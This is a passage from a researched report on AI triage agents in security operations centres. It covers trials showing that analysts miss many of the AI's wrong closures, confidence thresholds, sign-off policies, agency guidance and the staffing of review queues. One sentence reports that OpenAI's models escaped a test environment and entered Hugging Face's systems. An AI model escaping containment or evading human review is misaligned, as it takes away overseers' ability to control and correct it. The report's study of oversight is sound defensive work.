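Even when reviewers see the agent's verdicts, they catch 11 of the 20 attacks it cleared. That is hard to call "little benefit", though the benefit shrinks as the agent improves. The last row shows the result if analysts who cannot see a "harmless" verdict do as well as the control group. They would catch about 17 of the 20, but they would also call over a third of the harmless emails malicious, and someone would have to check those.

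Bono compares closing by default with only one kind of review, in which the analyst sees the AI's verdict first. Hiding the verdict from all analysts may create too much work for a full queue, but it should be manageable for an audit sample. In the earlier audit example, the upper bound would rise from 4 a day to about 7 if auditors missed 46% of wrong closures, but only to about 5 if they missed 17%.

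### How far the trial's results carry over

Microsoft sells the agent it tested, which is a reason to be cautious about the productivity figures. That is less reason to doubt the 46%, because a vendor has little to gain from showing that its product leads analysts to miss attacks.

The planted mistakes could make the results too optimistic. An agent's real mistakes probably fall on emails that are also hard for people, so even unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of them. An explanation borrowed from another email may also be less convincing than one the agent writes for its own mistake. But the analysts did not know the company whose mail they were judging, and a SOC's own staff might spot things they could not.

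Each analyst saw only one alert that the AI had wrongly closed, so the trial cannot show whether people become more careful after the AI has misled them. The size of the effect is also uncertain. About 26 of 56 Aware analysts missed the wrongly cleared attack, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group, which is consistent with a true difference of 12 to 46 percentage points. Bono could tell analysts how accurate the AI was, which few SOCs can do.

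Phishing is also easier to review than many alerts, because most of the evidence is in the email. An analyst checking the payroll login described earlier would have to search several logs to find what the AI missed. Field evidence does not show whether analysts catch mistakes like that. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) records seven outright disagreements at a university SOC, and in all of them the AI labeled the activity malicious and the analyst judged it harmless.

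### The Cloud Security Alliance study

Another randomized study found that analysts were more accurate with AI, but it does not appear to have tested what they do when the AI is wrong. For the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 people with experience in SOCs or incident response investigated two simulated alerts. One concerned unauthorised access to cloud storage, and the other a series of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. Some participants used an agent from the vendor Dropzone AI, and the others used ordinary tools.

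People with the agent finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster than people without it, and the quality of their work declined less between the two. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, says they were also 22% and 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% against 86% for the first alert and 85% against 81% for the second, which are gains of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may come from different measures. Dropzone supported the project, though the Alliance says it had no influence on the content.

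Both alerts had already been escalated, and participants had to confirm a malicious finding. The Alliance's published summary mentions no case of the agent giving a wrong verdict. If the agent was right both times, a participant who copied its answer would score as well as one who checked it.

Virtualization Review also takes the participants' confidence, which both groups rated at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, as a sign that they did not rely too much on the AI. But over-reliance does harm when the AI is wrong, and people who rely on a correct answer have good reason to be confident. A SOC can use this study to estimate how much time an agent might save, but not how many wrong closures its analysts would catch.

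### Automation bias in other work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. The Aware group's results fit this description. People who review AI output in other fields also miss many of its mistakes.

Doctors in an experiment by Biro and colleagues reviewed patient messages drafted by AI, some with planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They were about as likely to notice missing information as a false statement. The low catch rate suggests that an expert's approval may not remove most mistakes. It does not prove automation bias, since doctors might miss the same errors in a colleague's draft.

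In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. They also rejected 10% of the correct ratings. The experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 17% of them where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong. People who have already recorded a judgment may be less influenced by an AI, whether it is right or wrong.

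The AI's tone also matters. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people who were not security analysts look for phishing emails or network intrusions with and without a language model's help, in either order. The help made them more accurate overall, but they accepted definite-sounding answers more readily whether or not these were correct, so confident mistakes did more damage. In pilot tests, models that agreed too easily also swayed people's decisions, and the researchers had to instruct the models to keep to their own analysis. Each person judged only a few cases, and the models are now several years old, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to tone than of how much today's models would help.

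People can also trust a machine too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes an experiment in which 127 people benefited less from a diagnostic aid than they could have. The shortfall grew as the aid became more useful. In Microsoft's trial, too, the Aware group rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts. Telling analysts to be more sceptical could therefore make them reject more correct verdicts as well as more wrong ones.

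People are slower to notice when a reliable agent gets slightly worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid whose reliability sometimes fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. They were less likely to report a small fall if the aid had started at 90% than if it had started at 75%. A SOC therefore cannot count on reviewers to notice a decline before its audits measure it.

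### When attacks are rare

One email in five was malicious in Microsoft's trial, but attacks are far rarer among alerts closed by AI. A person who reviewed 100 closures a day from the hypothetical agent that missed one attack in five would see an attack about once every 475 days.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the classic image-search experiment cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

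*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) looked for the same effect in email. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks when software removes more of them. If the effect carries over to alerts, a better AI triage agent would make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes.

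Later email studies only partly support the low prevalence effect. Sarno and Neider's *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (2021) found in one experiment that people were worse at telling phishing from legitimate email when phishing was rare, but its participants did little better than chance throughout. Wei's master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (2023), tried to replicate the effect with real emails at phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in misses. At a rate of 1%, each of Sawyer and Hancock's participants would have seen only about three attacks, so chance can easily affect such results.

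The evidence from visual search is much stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The "harmless" label seems to have produced the same pattern in Microsoft's trial. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can mean that journals favoured striking results, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the published average. Reading logs is also quite different from scanning a picture, so these findings may not fully apply to security analysts.

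#### Feedback

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether coloured dots were blue or purple while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. They called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't.

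Analysts usually hear about their false alarms but seldom about their wrong closures. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people become more reluctant to report targets when they notice their own false alarms, so hearing mostly about false alarms could discourage analysts from challenging the AI. But their experiment did not test feedback on false alarms alone.

#### Reducing the misses

Adding extra targets can help people find rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In another experiment with two possible targets, the extra displays mainly helped people find whichever target appeared in them. Planted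 phishing cases may therefore do little to help a reviewer recognise a stolen administrator account.

Becker and colleagues also list remedies with disappointing results. Making people wait before they answered did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having a second person search produced mixed results. In a SOC, a compulsory delay on the approve button or a second signature may therefore not fix the problem.

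Reviewers may catch more of the AI's mistakes if a SOC asks them how likely an alert is to be an attack, instead of offering only "approve" and "reject". *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a field experiment on a medical platform where people look for a rare type of blood cell. People missed fewer of these cells when they gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, and when the cases used for feedback were more evenly split between those with the cell and those without.

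### Explanations and confidence scores

To act on a probability, a SOC has to decide how large a chance of an attack it will accept. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for this. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *M* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of a needless escalation. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *pM*, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Escalation is the cheaper choice when:

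*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a needless escalation, the SOC should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being an attack. That includes an alert the AI is 90% confident is harmless. If a miss does a thousand times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. By this rule, a card that reads "harmless, 95% confidence" is often a reason to investigate further, though it will reassure most people. The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the verdicts with that score are correct.

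Chowdhury and Tanvir also simulated analysts who trusted a badly calibrated confidence score and escalated only when it reached 70%, rather than the baseline of 50%. They missed more attacks, but that follows from the higher threshold. No real analysts took part, so the simulation cannot show how people respond to such a score.

Rajhans (2026), who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested four kinds of explanation in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security triaged simulated alerts. They judged 65% of alerts correctly with a confidence bar alone and 71% with two or three sentences of written reasons. Accuracy was 78% with counterfactuals, which show how the recommendation would change if some fact were different, and 82% with a confidence bar they could expand to read the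 reasons. Counterfactuals took the most mental effort. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, and 42% of participants said they glanced at the confidence bars but rarely inspected the details.

Each person saw only four alerts with each of the four kinds of explanation. Nobody worked without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that any kind is better than none. Rajhans also does not report accuracy separately for alerts the AI got wrong. A more convincing explanation could raise overall accuracy by persuading people to accept the AI's correct verdicts while also leading them to miss more of its mistakes.

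*Lending a Hand* reports on a larger experiment in which 453 people sorted phishing from legitimate email, some of them with the kinds of support that email programs offer. Participants appreciated the support, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Analysts' satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it helps them catch errors.

The reasons an AI gives for a "harmless" verdict can also fit some malicious emails. In one of Bono's examples, the agent explains that it found no suspicious requests, no attachments and no signs of malware. Because statements like these fit many emails, Bono could move explanations from harmless emails to attacks without creating an obvious contradiction. A reviewer learns more from a fact that would be hard to reconcile with an attack, such as a record that the payroll clerk had booked a trip to the place the login came from.

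Another option is to show analysts evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool that presents the evidence for and against each type of intrusion and leaves the classification to the analyst. It also notes that a related method, delaying the AI's recommendation, may make people rely on the AI less when it is wrong, but may also lead experienced analysts who already distrust AI to ignore good advice.

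A SOC could also hide only the reassuring verdicts, marking the alerts that the AI considers malicious and leaving the rest unlabelled. In *The message matters*, people searched mammograms for cancer with a computer's help. They still relied on it too much, but they missed fewer cancers when it displayed a definite message only for a suspected cancer than when it labelled every image as showing cancer or not. Hiding the reassuring verdicts in a SOC would work only if reviewers also saw some unlabelled alerts that the AI had not judged. Otherwise, they would soon learn that a missing label means "harmless".

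## Choosing which AI decisions need a signature

Analysts who review the AI's closures catch some of the wrong ones but miss many others. A SOC has to decide whether this review is worth an analyst's time for every closure, some or none.

Practitioners, vendors and government agencies disagree about which AI decisions need human sign-off, partly because they often discuss closing an alert and responding to an attack as if they were the same decision. An argument for letting AI lock a suspicious account may not justify letting it dismiss an alert.

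### A person approves every closure

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, a majority of whom preferred AI that assists with triage to AI that automates it. Only a minority would trust a language model to decide alone. A majority also wanted the AI to lean toward false alarms and leave the final check to people, reasoning that an analyst can check and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack can be far more expensive.

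Another argument for this arrangement is that an AI that misreads a pattern will probably misread it every time, whereas one analyst may notice what another misses. Analysts who stop doing triage may also lose the skill, a concern one interviewee raised.

These are opinions, and some come from experience with general-purpose chatbots that knew little about the organisation. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspected data theft. An agent with access to the firm's backup schedule might not make that mistake. No interviewee reported using a triage tool that drew on the SOC's own past alerts.

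Microsoft's phishing trial gives a rough price for universal sign-off. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. They caught 54% of the wrong closures and wrongly reopened 14% of the correct ones. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 emails that the AI cleared takes 300 hours. The return depends on how many of them are attacks:

| | 1 in 20 is an attack | 1 in 1,000 is an attack |
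|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the 10,000 emails | 500 | 10 |
| Attacks that analysts catch | 270 | 5.4 |
| Hours of review per attack caught | 1.1 | 56 |
| Harmless emails reopened per attack caught | 5 | 259 |

The trial used the 1 in 20 rate. In a working SOC, attacks are probably rarer among the alerts the AI closes, possibly much rarer than 1 in 1,000.

Even for a rate of 1 in 1,000, 56 hours per attack caught is probably too low. The estimate assumes that analysts who see one attack in 1,000 emails stay as alert as those who saw one in 20, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that they may not. It also assumes that the AI's real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, and it leaves out the time spent on reopened emails. If each reopened email takes another 15 minutes, the total rises to about 120 hours per attack caught. Analysts who rarely see attacks might reopen fewer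 harmless emails, which would save time, but they would probably also catch fewer attacks.

Spending that time may still be worthwhile. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, 120 hours cost $7,200, far less than a serious intrusion. But a SOC has a limited number of analysts, who could spend those hours on something more useful. Suppose the SOC can narrow the 10,000 emails to 1,000 that contain half of the attacks. Reviewing only those takes 30 hours, or about 11 hours per attack caught.

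### The AI closes by default

Microsoft's phishing agent works this way. Bono estimates that analysts who review only the emails it flags as malicious find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without the agent. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and about 12% of emails in the queue are malicious. If the agent misses a fifth of the attacks and 20% of emails are malicious, they find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from putting the malicious emails first and skipping the rest, and 17% comes from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and reasons.

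Closing by default with the less accurate agent caught 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% for analysts working without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had only about 50 people in each group and could easily have missed a real loss of several percentage points.

Closing alerts by default looks even better when nobody would otherwise investigate them. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, which found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated. Only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Both figures depend on what respondents told a company that sells AI investigation. Even if the figures are accurate, the neglected 55% may contain far fewer than 55% of the attacks, because analysts probably skip the alerts that look least dangerous.

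Managers in the interviews also cited the volume of alerts. The CISOs considered automation essential. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and remediate threats at machine speed. One analyst in the interviews similarly argued that a delayed response is riskier than a wrongly locked account, which an administrator can unlock the next day.

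Speed is a good reason to let AI lock an account during an attack, but a weaker reason to let it close alerts, because a harmless alert does no damage while it waits. Closing alerts helps analysts reach real attacks sooner, but so does moving the alerts the AI considers malicious to the front of the queue.

The main objection to closing by default is that a random audit will miss most of the individual attacks that the AI closes.

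### Approval depends on the alert

Government agencies generally recommend requiring approval for some AI actions and not for others. The most detailed advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security agency wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend that organisations:

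- classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility
- require human approval where an error would be costly, as with system resets or the deletion of critical records
- hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it
- decide for themselves when approval is necessary, and never leave that to the agent
- make agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain
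- give agents more autonomy in stages, and take it back after failures.

The six agencies also advise using AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A strict reading would rule out using an agent to close alerts about administrator accounts.

In separate guidance on AI in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". It limits autonomous actions to those narrowly scoped, approved in advance and reversible. The directorate again recommended approval points for higher-risk activities in a July statement (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It advised organisations to increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature.

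Reversibility is a good test of whether locking an account needs a signature, but it is misleading for closing an alert. An analyst can easily reopen a closed alert, but that will not recover data stolen in the meantime. Analysts may also have no reason to reopen it, whereas the owner of a wrongly locked account will complain when they try to log in. For closures, a SOC should instead ask how much an intruder could do before something else revealed the attack.

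The Directorate seems to accept some automatic filtering. In one of its example scenarios, an AI platform triages alerts and shows analysts the most important incidents, and the organisation comes to trust it to suppress false alarms. The scenario does not include anyone checking the suppressed alerts.

In the Russian trade article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, Antipov (2026) would let an AI investigate alone within powers granted in advance, but would place tighter limits on blocking systems, removing people's access and ending investigations. Antipov also distinguishes between closing an alert and ending the investigation around it. One alert may be false while related events still need attention.

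Under this approach, the same suspicious activity calls for different measures on a laptop, a backup server and a payment system. The SOC therefore needs an accurate list of what each machine does, who is responsible for it and what would happen if it stopped. Antipov warns that many organisations will buy an expensive agent and then discover that they have no such list.

Intruders often start with an unimportant account or machine. A payroll clerk's account, for example, may give access to systems that matter far more. A SOC that rates alerts only by the first account or machine involved will leave the early stages of serious attacks to the AI. Intruders who learn which alerts nobody reviews can also try to trigger only those.

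### When closing costs less than investigating

A variant of the formula that Chowdhury and Tanvir use can help a SOC decide which closures need a person. Let *C* be the cost of investigating an alert, which the SOC pays whether or not the alert is an attack, and *L* the loss that early detection would avoid if it is one. With *p* again the probability of an attack, closing is justified when:

*p* < *C* / *L*

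If an investigation costs $50 and early detection avoids a loss of $500,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,000.

*L* is usually smaller than the full cost of a breach, because it includes only the damage that catching the attack now would prevent. If another alert would expose the intruder tomorrow, *L* is the damage the intruder would do before then.

The rule also assumes that an investigation always detects an attack. If it detects only 54% of attacks, investigating brings less benefit and the threshold rises to about 1 in 5,400. Poor review makes automatic closure easier to justify, which is close to Bono's argument. But it is also a reason to improve the review, for instance by hiding the AI's verdict from the reviewer.

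The rule can favour closing alerts by default even when the agent misses many attacks. The invented agent at the start missed one attack in five. It closed 95,002 alerts, and two of them were real attacks. Investigating every closed alert at $50 each would cost about $4.75 million and avoid at most $1 million in losses, so a SOC could reasonably let this agent close alerts unseen. If each missed attack cost $5 million, the investigations could avoid up to $10 million and would be worth the money.

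#### Why the AI's stated confidence is not this probability

If the SOC took *p* from the AI's confidence score, an alert that the agent was 95% confident was harmless would have a *p* of 5%. That is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 threshold, so the agent would need a score above 99.99% before the SOC could let it close the alert.

A model can easily print such a number, but checking it would take about 30,000 clean audits of alerts with that score.

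The accuracy for a group of alerts can differ from the probability that the AI is right about a particular one. The 95% accuracy that Bono quoted to analysts for "harmless" verdicts, for example, averages over obvious newsletters and careful forgeries. It also depends on how common attacks are, since almost any agent's closures look accurate when attacks are rare.

A model's confidence may also be high because it has not detected that it lacks relevant information. The six agencies warn that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, rather than to detect when they lack the knowledge to answer. One engineer in the interviews had noticed that a model's reasoning can look sound even when its answer is wrong.

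In Canale's simulations, some attacks went unseen even though the model could close alerts only when it stated high confidence.

Confidence scores are still useful for sorting. A SOC can group closures by kind of alert, confidence and whether the logs were complete, then audit each group and use its measured rate of wrong closures as *p*. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber defence suggests asking vendors how a product signals low confidence and what it does in those cases.

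### When the AI escalates an alert

Escalating an alert already sends it to a person, but the SOC still has to decide what the AI may do until someone responds.

An AI agent can usually collect evidence safely, for example by searching more logs or copying data that might soon disappear. Containment (stopping an intruder from going further) interrupts somebody's work if the AI is wrong. For internet-facing services, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* from America's standards agency (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) also lists automated lockdown as a possible use of AI, but says organisations must keep evaluating whether the tools are mature enough for their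 needs.

Practitioners disagree about this too. One analyst would rather risk wrongly locking an account than accept a delay, while another considers automated responses too risky. Both may be right, since the answer may depend on the system.

Suppose wrongly locking an ordinary account costs $100 in lost work, while waiting an hour for a person during a real attack costs $20,000. Locking the account is then cheaper once the probability of an attack exceeds 100 / (100 + 20,000), or about 0.5%. If wrongly disconnecting a payment system costs $200,000 and an hour's delay during an attack costs $500,000, the AI should disconnect it only when the probability exceeds about 29%. These probabilities have to come from measured results, not from the AI's stated confidence.

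One manager's model flagged the company's nightly backups. If it had been able to disconnect the backup server, it could have stopped those backups night after night.

A limit on how many actions the AI can take without approval also helps. An intruder might set off alerts on hundreds of accounts to make the AI lock out the staff. If the AI can lock only five accounts an hour on its own, the damage stays small and a person must approve the sixth lock.

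#### If nobody answers

An agent that stops and asks a person is safe only if someone responds, so the SOC has to decide in advance what happens if nobody does.

An unanswered alert should never close automatically. Some queues clear old items after a set time, so hundreds of alerts could close on a busy night without anyone deciding to close them. Silence should not count as approval for drastic action either, or the AI could wipe a server just because the analyst was busy.

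A safer default is to keep any containment in place and pass the alert to another named person after a fixed time. However, a block that never expires may cut off a legitimate business partner all weekend, while one that expires after an hour may let the intruder back in before anyone has reviewed the alert. The right time limit depends on which would do more harm.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test their fallback and escalation arrangements for when AI tools fail or produce unreliable results. A SOC can also stage an attack at 3 a.m. and measure how long someone takes to respond.

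### A worked policy for five kinds of alert

The manufacturing firm with the payroll alert could use the threshold rule to write its policy. The next table uses invented costs and audit results. No audit so far has found a wrong closure, and the last column gives the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong closures.

| Alert | Cost to investigate | Loss that early detection avoids | Threshold for closing | Audit checks so far | Upper bound on wrong closures |
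|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email that nobody has clicked on | $5 | $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Unusual login to an ordinary account | $50 | $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| New program on a laptop, matching an approved installation | $50 | $100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Unusual use of an administrator account | $100 | $2 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
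| Suspicious activity on a backup or payment server | $200 | $5 million | 1 in 25,000 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

The firm lets the AI close only the alerts for emails and approved programs, because only those two have an upper bound below the threshold. Both would still qualify if auditors recognised only 83% of wrong closures, as analysts without AI did in Microsoft's trial.

Using the upper bound this way is cautious. The true rate for unusual logins may already be low enough, but the firm cannot yet show it. The payroll alert is in this group, so an analyst has to approve its closure. After slightly more than 3,000 checks with no errors, the firm could let the AI close these alerts too.

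A security team would need about 60,000 clean checks before it could stop signing for alerts the AI closes on administrator accounts. At 50 a day, that would take more than three years, and the AI model would almost certainly have changed by then. In practice, a person will have to keep signing for these closures.

Alerts about approved programs need an extra precaution. The compromised 3CX update would have matched an approved installation at many companies, so the AI could have closed the alert on every laptop. The firm therefore has an analyst investigate the first alert about each new version of a program before the AI may close any others about that version.

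The AI may not close any of the five kinds of alert if a log it needs is missing, or if the alert belongs to an incident that a person is still investigating.

The firm's final policy also sets out what happens after an escalation:

| Alert | Who closes it | What the AI may do before a person answers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email that nobody has clicked on | AI, with random audits | Move all copies to quarantine | The email stays in quarantine, and the on-call analyst gets the alert after 4 hours |
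| Unusual login to an ordinary account | Analyst, until the audits support automatic closure | End the session and lock the account, up to five accounts an hour | The account stays locked, and the on-call analyst gets a call after 30 minutes |
| New program on a laptop, matching an approved installation | Analyst for the first alert on each version, then AI with random audits | Disconnect the laptop from the network, up to five laptops an hour | The laptop stays disconnected, and the on-call analyst gets a call after 30 minutes |
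| Unusual use of an administrator account | Analyst, for every alert | End the session, and lock the account if another administrator can still log in | The on-call analyst gets a call after 10 minutes and the SOC manager after 20 |
| Suspicious activity on a backup or payment server | Senior analyst, after checking with the server's owner | Save evidence, but leave the server running | The SOC manager and the server's owner get a call after 10 minutes and the CISO after 20; only a person may disconnect the server |

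## Calculating the review load and arranging shifts

The manufacturing firm's policy requires an analyst to approve certain closures and someone to answer each escalation within a set time. The firm can meet those requirements only if enough people are on shift.

### From alerts to analysts

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each alert 10 minutes. The work would take 750 hours a day, and the calculation assumes eight-hour shifts without breaks. Because alerts arrive seven days a week and most people work five, the organisation would have to employ about 130 analysts, and more to cover holidays and sickness.

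TandemTrace, a vendor, sponsored the paper, which uses its platform as an example. The arithmetic is sound, but few organisations get that many alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) cites reports of anywhere from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, and one source that puts the median organisation at roughly 100. At 100 alerts a day, two analysts could spend 10 minutes on each alert.

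Suppose the larger organisation buys an AI agent that closes 90% of its alerts, and a person signs off on every closure:

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing off on AI-closed alerts | 4,050 | 1 | 67.5 |
| Investigating AI-escalated alerts | 450 | 20 | 150 |
| Total | 4,500 | | 217.5 |

The organisation now needs about 27 analysts a day instead of 94. The AI closes 90% of the alerts but removes less than 90% of the work, because the alerts it leaves are harder than average. Twenty minutes is a reasonable guess for each of these. Casoria and colleagues assume 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one, based on their own experience and a review by senior practitioners. These times average 20 minutes across their mix of alerts that reach analysts.

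One minute per closure looks too short, because analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial spent 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. At that rate, the 4,050 closures take 121.5 hours and the organisation needs 34 analysts. If the AI escalates 15% of alerts instead of 10%, the organisation needs 36 analysts even at one minute per closure.

A manager can also start from the staff available. Five analysts with no other duties have 40 hours a day between them, or about 36 seconds for each of the 4,050 closures. In 36 seconds an analyst can read the AI's summary, but probably can't search a log.

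#### Time saved by missing mistakes

For cases where the analyst works with the AI's answer, Casoria and colleagues give a formula for the average time. Let *τ* be the time the case would take without AI, *E* the share of AI answers that are correct, *η* the fraction of *τ* that the analyst still needs when the answer is correct (including time spent checking it), and *β* the extra time that a wrong answer costs, also as a fraction of *τ*. The average time is:

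*τ* [*Eη* + (1 − *E*)(1 + *β*)]

If a case takes 20 minutes without AI, a correct AI answer that halves the work reduces it to 10 minutes, and a wrong answer that adds 10% raises it to 22. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the average is 11.2 minutes per case.

The formula is accurate only if the analyst notices every wrong answer and redoes the work. If the analyst notices only half of them, the other half take 10 minutes each, just like correct answers, and the average falls to 10.6 minutes. The less careful analyst looks more productive, so a SOC shouldn't set its staffing by the fastest reviewers.

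Casoria and colleagues also found that most of the AI deployments they simulated would lose money. For the most accurate models, full autonomy improved the finances far more than removing the extra cost of wrong answers. A SOC that buys an agent to save money will therefore be under pressure to cut human review.

A buyer also cannot predict the review load from an agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. The second system may have given better signs of which answers were wrong. At 4,500 alerts a day, that gap would mean about 430 more reviews.

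### Why a busy queue is slow

A team can have enough hours in the day and still keep an urgent alert waiting, because alerts don't arrive evenly. Take one reviewer who handles 10 cases an hour on average. The simplest queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, that handling times also vary at random, and that the reviewer always takes the oldest case first. If *λ* cases arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle *μ*, the average time in hours from arrival to completion is:

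*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to completion | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 78% |

Filling the reviewer's 12 idle minutes in each hour with more cases causes long delays. Going from 8 cases an hour to 9.5 gets 19% more work done, but each case takes four times as long, including time in the queue. Under the manufacturing firm's policy, the on-call analyst gets a call if nobody has answered a login alert after 30 minutes. With a reviewer this busy, most of the alerts would trigger that call.

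The delay also gives intruders time to spread to other machines. This takes them an average of 48 minutes after they break into the first one, according to a figure from the security company CrowdStrike cited by the SANS Institute.

Two reviewers finish cases sooner if they share one queue than if each has a separate one, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. If 19 cases an hour arrive for the pair, sharing cuts the average turnaround from two hours to about one. Uniform cases also shorten turnaround. If every case took exactly six minutes, a single reviewer receiving 9.5 cases an hour would also average only about an hour. AI triage tends to remove the short, similar cases and leave a more varied mix, so the same total hours of work can produce a longer queue.

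Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, describe the first-line queue at a SOC they studied with the US Army Research Lab. About 1,919 alerts arrived each hour, and the analysts had capacity for 1,920. They spent about 15 seconds on each alert, judging its severity and deciding whether it needed a detailed inspection. At that speed, eight analysts provide that capacity. If one were absent, the backlog would grow by about 240 alerts an hour, and within a day the average wait would pass four hours, which the lab considered unacceptable.

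The SOC therefore planned for analysts to spend 80% of their time on alerts. In a surge, it could use the other 20%, along with managers and on-call staff.

#### Surges

The queueing model underestimates surges because it assumes that alerts arrive independently of one another. An attack campaign or the announcement of a new software flaw can set off thousands of alerts at once. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) analysed about 251 million alerts from sensors at an American university. Critical alerts averaged 5.6 a minute but reached 1,225 in the busiest minute. The counts varied about six times as much from minute to minute as the model would predict. These were raw sensor alerts, and software would group many of them before an analyst saw any, so surges in an analyst's queue should be less extreme.

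Recovery from a surge depends on spare capacity. If a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour and normally receives 8, clearing 40 extra cases that arrive at once takes 20 hours, at 2 extra cases an hour. If the reviewer normally receives 9.5 cases an hour, it takes 80 hours. The daily average may hardly show the surge, even though every case that arrives before the reviewer catches up waits longer.

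An intruder can also cause a surge on purpose. In simulations, Shah and colleagues looked for ways to overwhelm software that decided when to call in the reserve. The software could add inspections only in blocks of 60, so an attacker who sent extra alerts in smaller batches could use up the reserve with relatively few alerts and then flood the queue. The researchers retrained the software against this tactic, and further searches found no other that worked.

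### Attention over a shift

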